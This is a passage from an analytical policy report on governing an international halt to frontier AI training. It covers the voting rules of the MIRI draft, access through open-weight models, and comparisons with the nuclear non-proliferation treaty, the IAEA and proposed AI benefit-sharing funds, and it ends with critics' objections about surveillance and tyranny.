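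Countries can also seek access to AI without agreeing to a halt. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founding members include Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Russia, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organization's aims. At the launch, President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses over five years. This promise is modest, but an agency enforcing a halt would have to offer the same countries enough to make up for the limits it imposed.

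### Who would have the votes

According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Secretary-General Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". In the MIRI draft, however, the main decisions belong to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body, and adopts a budget that its own members pay for. It can also amend the agreement without a vote by the other member countries, which may recommend changes, join debates by invitation and attend a review conference every three years.

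The Council could admit other states. Scher and colleagues have in mind those with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but leave the choice to negotiation. Changes to the governance structure require consensus in the Council, so the United States and China could apparently each block a new member.

Bargaining power would not guarantee membership either. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic position complicates joining. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does at its nuclear facilities without having joined the nuclear treaty. It would then have to meet obligations that it had no vote on.

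Scher and colleagues present the Council as an imitation of the IAEA's Board of Governors. The two make decisions very differently:

| Body | Seats | Usual rule for decisions | Who can block a decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's Executive Council | 2 at first | Consensus | Any member |
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | Majority, with two-thirds for the budget | Nobody |
| IAEA General Conference | One for each member state, 178 in 2024 | Majority, with two-thirds for some matters | Nobody |

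The IAEA's Board designates 13 of its 35 members, mainly from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. The General Conference elects the other 22, with seats reserved for each region. Each governor has one vote. In June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, despite opposition from China and Russia. Every member state has an equal vote in the General Conference, but the Board does most of the governing.

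The nuclear powers could accept majority voting partly because the IAEA mainly inspects other countries. They have voluntarily opened some civil sites to the agency, but its Board has no authority over their weapons. A halt would bind the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and neither is likely to let 33 other governments decide how large its training runs may be. Copying the Board's voting rules would do more to meet the exclusion objection, but it would also make both countries less likely to join.

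The consensus rule makes agreement harder as the Council grows. Suppose that each member would support 90 percent of proposals, independently of the others. Two members would both support 0.9², or 81 percent, of them. Five would all support 59 percent, and 35 would all support only 2.5 percent. Real governments influence one another, so the decline would be less steep, but Scher and colleagues are right that a small Council could react faster.

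That is a good argument for letting a few states lower a training limit in an emergency, but a weaker one for letting the same two governments veto exceptions for medical research or plans for dividing a limited supply of chips. A larger board could decide such matters by majority vote without loosening the halt.

The Council would also have the final say in disputes. A government that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the complaining state could ask the Council to judge the case. The Council could order more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend action to disrupt its AI projects. But it apparently could not rule against the United States or China without the accused country's consent.

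Scher and colleagues took much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is better protected against such vetoes. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it, whereas the MIRI draft requires every member of its own Council to agree. The convention also mentions the International Court of Justice as a place to settle disputes, while the draft provides for no outside court.

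### Using, adapting and building

A clinic that wants help with diagnosis needs a good model and a reliable connection, and it need not care who trained the model. For users like this, access to finished systems could answer much of the exclusion objection, provided that the price was reasonable and the access lasted. How long it lasts depends on the form it takes:

| Form of access | Can the country adapt the system during a halt? | Who can end the access? |
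|---|---|---|
| Questions sent over the internet | Only as far as the provider allows | The provider, immediately |
| Rented computing power | Yes, within the training limits | The operator, immediately |
| Weights held under licence | Yes, under inspection | The licensor, if it can recover or disable every copy |
| The country's own chips | Yes, within the training limits | Exporters, gradually, or at once if the chips need permission to run |
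| Weights that anyone can download | Yes, within the training limits | Nobody, though running them still takes chips |

Some countries also want to build their own models, and MIRI's limits leave a certain amount of room for that. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every weight in the model and every token of text. Another rule of thumb recommends about 20 tokens for each weight. A model with *N* weights then needs

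6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP

With 10²² FLOP, a ministry in Dhaka could train a model with about 9 billion weights on about 180 billion tokens without asking anyone for approval. If American and Chinese inspectors approved, it could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a model with about 90 billion weights. The smaller model could be useful for translation or for answering routine questions, but it would be far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. Bengali text alone might not supply enough tokens, so the ministry might have to add other languages.

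Defenders of a halt can reply that hardly any country would build frontier models anyway. By Belfield's count, only four or five technology giants and their partner AI companies could afford to in 2024, and Belfield expected a leading cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030. On this view, price already excludes most of the world, and a halt would at least stop the leaders from pulling further ahead.

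But price, unlike a legal limit, is a temporary barrier. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ about four years later, and many more countries could afford it. A halt that also stopped research into better algorithms would deliberately close off this way of catching up, because the same progress would spread the ability to build dangerous systems. An agency could compensate countries for this loss, for example with access to finished models, but it could not let them build freely without abandoning the halt.

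Countries that only use models also remain dependent on those who make them. A provider decides which languages a model handles well, what it refuses to discuss and when to retire an old version. An agency could write some protection into its contracts, such as minimum notice before access ends. But those contracts would have to be enforced against American or Chinese companies, and under MIRI's draft the only body able to enforce them would be controlled by the US and Chinese governments, which have the strongest interest in the outcome.

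### Open-weight models

Countries can also get access through open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A government doesn't need a certificate or a seat on a council to use one. It can keep a copy on its own machines, change it, and continue using it even if its relations with the developer worsen.

Open-weight models would be more valuable under a halt than they are now. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which have published weights. The MIRI draft would ban anyone from training comparable models by the same methods, but countries could keep using the copies they had. The ban would also prevent developers of closed models from training much larger successors, so open models would not fall further behind, as they do when development continues.

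The limits on further training would leave governments considerable room to adapt existing models. A government could use up to 10²² FLOP without permission and ten times as much with approval. For a model with 70 billion weights, 10²² FLOP is enough to train on about 24 billion tokens, several times the length of the English Wikipedia. For a country that mainly wants existing AI to work in its own languages and institutions, this may be better than anything the proposed agencies would provide, although the country would still need chips to run the adapted model.

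The other proposals leave less room for open weights. In Belfield's scheme, regulators could refuse to authorise the release of a frontier model that failed outside tests, and this would presumably cover public downloads as well as chatbots. The allied laboratory would give weights only to licence holders and monitor them to prevent copying. Hausenloy and colleagues want to prevent the spread of advanced models outside their consortium, so only the consortium could release a new open model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP or more. They would not restrict narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging.

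Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to agree on standards for releasing weights, to reduce the risk that people use open models to make weapons such as pathogens. Nobody can take back weights once they are published, which attracts countries that fear being cut off but worries advocates of a halt. If a published model later proved dangerous to run, the coalition could restrict only the machines that ran it, and it would not monitor clusters of 16 H100s or fewer.

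## The nuclear peaceful-use bargain and AI development funds

A free copy of a model's weights is of little use to a country that lacks the chips, electricity and engineers to run it. During a halt, an AI development fund would pay for these in countries that had promised not to build their own frontier systems. Advocates usually base such a deal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is more than half a century old, so we can check how much of the help it promised was delivered.

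### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) traces today's nuclear rules and institutions back to this speech. The IAEA opened in 1957 but never became the large uranium store Eisenhower had described. Civil nuclear technology spread mostly through agreements between pairs of governments.

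The treaty, which entered into force in 1970, turned the idea into an exchange. Three of its articles contain most of the bargain:

- Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, so that they cannot secretly divert civil nuclear material to weapons.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
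- Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

These promises are not equally firm. Under Article III, a country signs an agreement and admits inspectors, and the IAEA's Board can find it in breach. Article IV doesn't say how much help anyone must give. Article VI requires negotiations but sets no deadline, although the International Court of Justice concluded in 1996 that they must lead to disarmament. In 2000, the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Tariq Rauf, writing in InDepthNews, considers this a solemn legal commitment, but all five still have nuclear weapons. A country considering joining a halt would want to know which of these three articles its promised benefits would resemble.

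### What members received

The IAEA provides help mainly through its technical cooperation programme. In 2024, the programme had €135.4 million and supported 151 countries and territories, according to the IAEA, an average of less than €900,000 each. Its budget was about $146 million, less than the $191 million worth of compute that Google used to train a single model, Gemini Ultra, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). At $30,000 a chip, the programme's entire budget, split evenly, would have bought each recipient about 32 H100s.

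Most of this money is voluntary. The IAEA sets a yearly target for its Technical Cooperation Fund and calculates each member's share, but no member has to pay. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* records a payment of $3.93 million as a "voluntary assessed contribution".

The arrangement has worked better than one might expect. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) shows that members paid between 92 and 99 percent of the target each year from 2015 to 2024. In 2024, they paid €91.2 million of a €96 million target. Of 177 member states, 111 paid their share in full, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Many of those 50 owed only a few thousand euros, though Spain owed nearly €2 million. The United States and China, whose shares made up about 40 percent of the target, each paid almost all of what they owed.

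Developing countries are still dissatisfied, because a fund can meet a low target every year without providing enough money. The G-77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, welcomed the payment of 99.6 percent of the 2025 target but complained that resources were not "sufficient, assured and predictable" and had not kept up with the number of countries asking for help. New resources for the programme had fallen in 2025. The bloc also dislikes the growing use of extra donations outside the fund, which rose from 15 percent of the programme's resources in 2015 to 25 percent in 2024. These donations may not be repeated, so recipients can't rely on them to plan long-term projects such as cancer centres.

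Donors see it differently. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026) puts contributions from the EU and its members at more than €26 million in 2025, and recommends stricter priorities and new donors. Similarly, the IAEA's members have frozen its regular 2026 budget with no allowance for inflation, which also leaves less money for inspections in real terms.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) makes it possible to compare spending on help and inspection:

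| Activity in 2026 | Planned spending | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | €171.4 million | Regular budget, which members must pay |
| Technical cooperation projects | €129.1 million | Voluntary payments |
| Management of technical cooperation | €31.1 million | Regular budget |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | €47.7 million | Regular budget |
| Nuclear techniques for health, farming and the environment | €48.5 million | Regular budget |

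If the last four rows count as promotion, the IAEA plans to spend about 50% more on promotion than on inspection, so the common complaint that it neglects its promises in favour of policing is not quite right about total spending. The complaint is right about how certain the funding is, because members must pay for the inspectors (although the agency wants another €40 million in donations for verification), while most of the money for projects is voluntary.

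The kind of help has also changed from what Eisenhower promised. Of the €129.1 million for projects, €35.2 million is for human health and €17.6 million for food and agriculture, but only €6.9 million is for nuclear power. The programme does more for radiotherapy and pest control than for power stations. That may well be a better use of the money, but an AI fund could shift in the same way, from helping countries build an industry to sponsoring a few useful applications.

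### Fuel, export controls and India

A country that makes its own reactor fuel can use the same equipment to make material for a bomb. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to remove the need for countries to make their own fuel. It opened in 2017 and in 2019 received about 90 tonnes of uranium, enough for one large reactor. Donors provided $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett. A member state can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons, provided it accepts full inspection and pays the market price.

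Some countries suspect that they will have to give up rights in exchange for the fuel bank's guarantee of supply. In the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the movement's treaty members claim a sovereign right to the whole fuel cycle, including the production of fuel. They urge caution about fuel guarantees and object to export controls that keep equipment from developing countries. They fear that exporters will treat a guaranteed supply as a reason to refuse them the means to produce their own fuel. Countries offered AI access through a foreign company's servers may likewise suspect that it will be used as a reason to deny them the means to build their own systems.

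The G-77 and China also reject any conditions on technical cooperation, including a nuclear security requirement. The same objection would be a problem for a halt, since an AI fund that rewarded countries for accepting limits on training would be almost entirely conditional. The IAEA does not even require recipients to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, but it belongs to the agency and has received its help.

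India objects to the treaty itself, which recognises as nuclear powers only states that had tested a weapon before 1967. That includes China but not India, and Indian governments have long called the treaty discriminatory. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed a group to coordinate their export controls. In 2008, the group exempted India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India thus gained access to civil nuclear trade while keeping its weapons, which it would have had to give up to sign the treaty. A small state might conclude that refusing to sign works for countries that are large enough.

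The 2026 conference to review the treaty did not settle these disputes. Before it met, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026), a paper from an Indian defence institute, described a deep divide between states with and without nuclear weapons over disarmament and peaceful energy. The conference ended in May without agreement, the third in a row to do so (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the United States for insisting on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme, and the five nuclear powers for refusing to compromise. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also faults the five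 for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

Inspection has also failed in Iran. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had stopped all verification on the ground there in February. Still, only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. It is hard to say how much of that restraint came from the treaty, and harder to say how much came from Article IV, because many members had no wish for a bomb or relied on an ally that had one.

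### Whether civil help spread the bomb

Three studies disagree about whether peaceful nuclear help also spread the ability to make weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that a civil programme trains people and supplies materials, which makes a weapons programme look cheaper to a leader who later feels insecure.

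A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil help. Controlling for wealth and security threats reduces this bias but can't remove it, because the data don't record the government's real intentions. Agreements are also a crude measure of help, since one may provide a reactor and another only a training course.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, is closer to the present question because it examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and separating plutonium from used fuel, the two steps that can yield material for a bomb. The same doubt about intentions applies, but the study suggests that IAEA involvement was not enough to make every kind of help safe.

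Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that such programmes add technical skill, but argues that they also draw the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and make a country dependent on suppliers who can cut it off.

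Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann measured civil nuclear help and Miller measured power programmes. A country can receive help without having a power programme, and the plutonium for India's first bomb came from a research reactor. All three studies also depend on a small number of weapons programmes, so how a few debatable cases are classified can change the result. Miller's finding of no significant effect therefore doesn't establish that there is none.

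With events this rare, a large relative effect can still be a small absolute one. Suppose that civil help tripled a country's yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. These figures are invented. Over 30 years, the country's chance would rise from

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3 percent to 1 − 0.997³⁰ ≈ 9 percent

Most recipients would never try to build a bomb, but one would expect about six extra weapons programmes per 100 recipients. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each programme would be. People who believe that a single superintelligence could end human control will not accept a similar rate for AI.

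Brown and Kaplow's finding that the kind of help matters is more useful for an AI fund. The IAEA's 2026 plan gives the fuel cycle and waste management only €3.1 million of its project money, and help for cancer clinics is not a concern. AI's closest equivalent to the fuel cycle is a stock of chips and people who know how to train large models. Unfortunately, a country also needs both to build its own AI industry.

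### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, published the best-known AI version of the nuclear bargain in July 2024. Under this proposal, the United States and its democratic allies would lead a coalition open to most states willing to accept its terms. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members by controlling exports of chips, cloud computing and dangerous models. Members could keep training models under safety rules, so the proposal is not a halt. A halt would need much the same trade, but states would have to accept a heavier restriction in exchange for the benefits.

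The states that stood to gain most from AI would have to contribute, a firmer duty than under the IAEA's voluntary fund, though O'Keefe does not say how much. Help would go mainly to poorer members, who could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting them, chips reserved for running them, training for local staff, and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to lead in defining what they would receive. Some of them feel that nuclear help fell short of what was promised, and China may offer them technology with fewer conditions.

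In return, recipients would adopt the coalition's safety standards and help enforce its export controls. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and therefore its supply of frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe acknowledges the main risk, which is that a country might accept chips and model weights, then leave the coalition and keep them. The help therefore has to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", although either would be easy to achieve alone.

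If the coalition can switch off a data centre from abroad, it can stop a recipient that defects from using it, but the recipient can hardly rely on that data centre to run its hospitals or tax office. O'Keefe also warns that arms control bodies have always struggled for money, and that states may be no more generous this time.

### Resources, access and proceeds

Dennis and colleagues, half of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, divide benefit-sharing into three forms. Leading countries and companies can share the resources for making AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. The forms differ in who would pay and in what could go wrong:

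| Proposal | Who could pay | Who gains first | Likely condition | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | States that gain most from AI | Poorer member states | Safety rules and export controls | A recipient leaves with chips or weights |
| Shared resources | Governments, donors, cloud companies | Local AI developers | Audits and monitoring of the chips' work | More developers able to train dangerous systems |
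| Shared access | Governments through subsidies, companies through lower prices | People and firms already online | The provider's rules of use | Misuse, such as cyberattacks |
| Shared proceeds | AI companies or taxpayers | Governments or households | Set by the donor or fund | Little direct danger, but money can buy chips |

Compute is the most flexible resource to share, because a government could use it to train, adapt or run a model. That flexibility also makes it risky. Dennis and colleagues suggest offering it through the cloud, where the provider can check the kind of work and withdraw access. But chips achieve little without researchers and infrastructure. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there as of 2022, and only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. A fund might do more good at first by paying for cables and electricity,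 which also add very little risk.

Sharing access spares a country the cost of building anything. But in early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues noted that no leading developer had adjusted its prices to local incomes. They also noted that the market may spread some benefits without help. OpenAI supported that point later that year when it began selling a much cheaper plan in India, though the market will spread benefits first where there are many customers.

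Cash lets recipients decide what to spend it on. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and sent the surplus to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring. Governments could instead tax AI companies and increase foreign aid, or a public body could buy shares in the companies and pay out the dividends. The record of aid is discouraging, since only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

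In December 2025, researchers around the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a scheme that combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also sets out what countries need before they can use such help. The donors would be those who profit from AI, and the recipients would mainly be countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The transfer of technology and skills corresponds roughly to Article IV of the nuclear treaty, and the measures against dangerous capabilities to Article III. Redistribution goes further than the treaty, which never gave anyone a share of the reactor builders' profits. But technology transfer and non-proliferation conflict here, as they do in *Chips for Peace*, because an engineer who learns to adapt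 a permitted model learns much of what it takes to train a forbidden one.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) proposes controlled flows of compute, algorithms and data to developing countries, and cites a precedent from trade, the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Those provisions require only that rich members give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the poorest countries, and the companies are free to ignore the incentives.

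### Promises and money

Actual spending on AI for poorer countries is small beside the ambitions of these designs. The sums below are not strictly comparable, because they mix grants, loans, investments and a target:

| Source | Sum | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| US Export-Import Bank, 2020–2023 | Nearly $8 million | Finance for buying American AI technology |
| Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | £80 million | Commitment to AI programmes in Africa |
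| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, 2024 | $1 billion | Digital investment package for Kenya |
| Proposed UN fund, 2026 | $3 billion | Target for voluntary contributions |

The first three figures come from Dennis and colleagues. The UN fund grew out of a 2024 proposal by a UN advisory body. Secretary-General Guterres took it up at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and asked for $3 billion to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. That is generous compared with nuclear assistance, equaling about 20 years of IAEA technical cooperation at its 2024 level, but modest for the AI industry. It would buy about 100,000 H100s, with nothing left for buildings or power.

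Setting a funding target also does not ensure that anyone will contribute. The New Delhi summit produced a voluntary declaration that did not oblige any government to pay into a fund. The large sums announced there were commercial investments. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, each promised around $100 billion over several years, mostly for data centres and the energy to run them. These investments may benefit India greatly, but the investors expect a return, and a government in Niger or Laos cannot tell from them what it would receive.

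None of this money depends on accepting a halt. Countries can take the Kenyan package or the African programmes today and keep their right to train any model they can afford. A fund meant to win their consent to a halt would have to offer more, and nobody has yet estimated what the addition would cost.

### Where the analogy breaks

A government can own a power reactor without being close to having a bomb. The uranium in reactor fuel is usually 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a weapon typically needs about 90 percent. These numbers come from physics, so they will be the same in 50 years, and inspectors can measure them.

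Nothing comparable separates a permitted AI model from a forbidden one. Both run on the same chips, and most of the work of building the forbidden model may already be done in the permitted one. A developer can train it further, or let it compute for longer before it answers. The legal threshold between them is a number of operations, but as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

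The nuclear treaty also has an ambiguous technology at its centre, the centrifuge. Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the effort needed to enrich it for weapons, which is why the world has argued about Iran's centrifuges for more than 20 years. But most countries can enjoy nuclear medicine and electricity without owning a centrifuge, whereas a country that wants to adapt and run AI independently needs the ambiguous technology itself.

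The two agreements also differ in what countries give up. Members of the nuclear treaty renounce a weapon in exchange for help with electricity and medicine, whereas members of a halt would renounce better AI in exchange for help with a weaker version of it. The gap between the two versions would seem larger every year to a government that believed the better one would have cured diseases or raised wages.

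In one respect, however, a strict halt would treat countries more equally than the nuclear treaty does. The five recognised nuclear powers could keep their weapons and build more. MIRI's limits on new training would bind the United States and China from the first day, so poorer members would not have to rely on a promise like Article VI. The leaders would still have a large advantage from their existing models, but the limits would stop it from growing.

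That freeze complicates sharing. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use benefits to win international agreements, suggests giving other states models one to three generations behind the best. A country that is still developing AI can do this and keep its lead, because it will soon have something better. During a halt, last year's model may remain the best in the world for decades, so a country that shares it gives up its lead for good. The essay would call this power-sharing, meaning help that changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. It argues that a state may demand such help before it abandons an advanced AI programme.

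A halt does help with another problem the essay raises. Other states might not trust American promises if they thought AI would soon make the United States strong enough to break them without consequences. An effective halt would keep any country from becoming that strong through AI. It would bring smaller benefits than a successful race to superintelligence, but the promise to share them would be easier to believe.

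The other difficulty is that several of the designs depend on AI becoming enormously profitable, while a halt is meant to prevent the systems that would make it so. Hausenloy and colleagues count on a share of the economic gains to persuade countries to join at the start, but those gains would come only after the laboratory they propose had built systems it could control. Countries would therefore be making sacrifices now for income that may never arrive.

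Funds that begin above a profit threshold would suffer most. If a fund takes a share *s* of all profits *P* above a threshold *T*, it receives

*s* × (*P* − *T*), or nothing if *P* is below *T*

If the fund received 10 percent of industry profits above $100 billion, it would collect $20 billion when profits were $300 billion. If a halt cut profits by half, to $150 billion, the fund would receive $5 billion, a fall of three-quarters. If the halt cut profits by two-thirds, the fund would receive nothing, just when member countries were starting to ask what they had gained by signing.

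Companies' profits might not fall at first, because they would save what they now spend on training larger models and could go on selling their existing ones without fear of a better rival. But several companies already sell similar models, and others give theirs away, so competition would probably push prices down towards the cost of running the chips. That would leave very little profit to put into a fund, although cheap AI would itself benefit poorer countries, arguably more than most funds could.

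A halt fund would be more secure if it did not depend on profits. Governments could pay fixed yearly contributions under the treaty, as they do for the IAEA's inspectors, or deposit several years' money before the restrictions began. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions a similar arrangement in which states place valuable resources in escrow and lose them if they break the agreement. Each option would require the United States and China to commit public money to other countries' AI while forbidding their own companies to build better systems. In 2024, the two countries paid a total of about €38 million into the IAEA's fund.

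## Whether the critics accept these replies

Few critics of a halt have accepted these replies. Some looked into private verification and rejected it, some would accept a narrower version, and others have kept objecting without discussing it. Many of their judgments also predate the current designs or concern a different plan. Much of the argument about surveillance dates from 2023, before anyone had published the Oxford Martin design or the MIRI draft. The Chinese reactions of 2026 were to Amodei's pacing plan, which would keep American export controls in place.

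### The 2023 exchange over a "surveillance state"

Critics of compute limits, among them the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, had suggested that enforcing the limits would lead to something like a global surveillance state. In June 2023 the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that no one was proposing one. He argued that advanced chips are the hardest objects to manufacture, and that governments already restrict trade in many simpler things. Governments can already locate most people through their phones. A tracking system for chips could reveal less, because it could report nothing until someone had gathered enough chips to break the limit. Officials who wanted to search a data centre could apply for a warrant.

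For monitoring inside data centres, Mowshowitz relied on Shavit's scheme of random snapshots and replayed training. He wrote that it would catch large training runs without otherwise disturbing users' privacy, "if indeed such technological solutions are possible", but admitted in the same post that he could not judge the technical claims. He also granted that such a regime raised grave privacy concerns, though he thought existing surveillance raised graver ones.

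A commenter replied that the headline was glib and would persuade only people who already agreed. The reply made four points, and later evidence supports most of them.

Shavit's paper was closer to a research project than to a solution. It described its design as high-level, identified some open problems, and warned that the guarantees might have to shrink if those problems proved unsolvable. Engineers have made progress since, but the best-known trials of private evaluation did not check a training run.

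The commenter also expected monitoring to widen. Watching data centres works only while large training runs need them, and researchers were already learning to train models over the internet. If they succeeded, the commenter wrote, surveillance would become more invasive. MIRI's research ban is partly an attempt to avoid this, though it shifts the burden from computer owners to researchers. Mowshowitz had anticipated part of this problem, accepting in his post that cheaper hardware might, decades later, force a choice between restricting ordinary machines and letting anyone train a dangerous system.

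The commenter's third point was political. He or she questioned whether governments would choose a private design even if one worked, and argued that the drawbacks should be judged for the system governments would actually build. Nothing since 2023 refutes this, and the designs that advocates consider ready are the intrusive ones. The MIRI draft begins with continuous physical access to the chips, and under the AI Frontiers proposal, inspectors would read a company's messages and code. Great powers have a strong motive to protect their own secrets, but much less reason to protect the privacy of a foreign hospital's data centre.

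Finally, the commenter objected to governments deciding which AI systems may exist. If AI systems come to do most of the thinking that matters, this control gives a government power over everyone who depends on them. The commenter thought such control might raise the risk of catastrophe but might still be necessary. No chip design resolves this objection, because even a perfectly private inspection enforces someone's decision about what people may build.

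### An expert who looked for a private mechanism

The most informative rejection came later, from a critic who had wanted the idea to work. This critic was an expert on AI training and inference workloads and had played a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls. The critic spent months searching for a mechanism that would stop only the excessively risky uses of chips and preserve everyone else's privacy, then concluded that there probably wasn't one and that the history of computing offered no meaningful precedent.

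Much of the argument compares AI chips with uranium. A government can ensure that uranium is used only to generate electricity without knowing anything about the households that use the electricity. An AI chip is more like the electricity than the uranium, because it has countless legitimate uses and people run their work directly on it. Strictly controlling chips therefore means intruding on the people who use them. Whoever ran such a regime would also hold great power, which seemed especially dangerous to the critic while democracies were weakening. The result could be a permanent authoritarian society, possibly worse than no future at all.

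The search set a harder test than a halt requires, because telling a risky application from a harmless one means understanding the work, whereas an inspector enforcing a training threshold needs to know only how large the run was. Designs such as FlexHEG are meant for this easier task. But a simple limit on size also stops many harmless projects, and once existing models can do dangerous research by themselves, inspectors must judge applications again. The critic's conclusion is therefore weaker against a high cap on training than against a low cap that also covers how people use models.

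The same essay accepted certain export restrictions as justifiable, along with rules requiring sellers of computing power to know their customers. It asked only that people weigh the growing risks as controls became more severe. Aguirre's high caps might pass that test, but MIRI's limit of 16 chips probably would not.

### Belrose, Barnett and Hanson

Other critics objected to a halt because of how enforcing it would affect world politics. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, published an essay against a pause during an online debate in September 2023. She doubted that a worldwide pause could be established, and thought that even if it could, it would do more harm than good because the global institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much. Belrose left the argument for the second claim to two other participants, Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope, and focused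 on how a pause would go wrong in practice.

One of those practical problems bears on the later designs. Belrose expected a realistic pause to leave hardware research alone, because chips have so many other uses. If the computing power available per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, the gain after *t* years would be

2^(*t* / 2.5)

which comes to 16 times after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Developers could use all of it on the day the pause ended, and AI might then improve in one dangerous jump. The MIRI draft answers this directly by restricting research on AI chips and allowing a cap on their production. It does so by widening the controls, however, and Belrose's other objection was that the controls would be too strong. An advocate cannot easily satisfy both complaints at once.

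Barnett's position was more conditional. His essay opposed an indefinite pause because it would probably require something close to a world government, but he was quite uncertain about a brief one. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that he would be fine with "nice regulations that can prevent dangerous AIs" if anyone knew how to write them. This was about as close as any of these critics came to accepting the principle of verification.

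Supporters of a pause gave Barnett two answers. One was that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, because people and states would give up the pause before they accepted it. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had been enormously influential in the twentieth century. The other answer, from David Manheim, was that nobody serious was asking for all progress to stop. He argued that governments could keep banning unsafe systems and permit particular ones as experts found them safe, much as a state can forbid nuclear tests and still allow laboratory work on reactors. He thought it foolhardy not to build a stop button merely because it might prove unnecessary.

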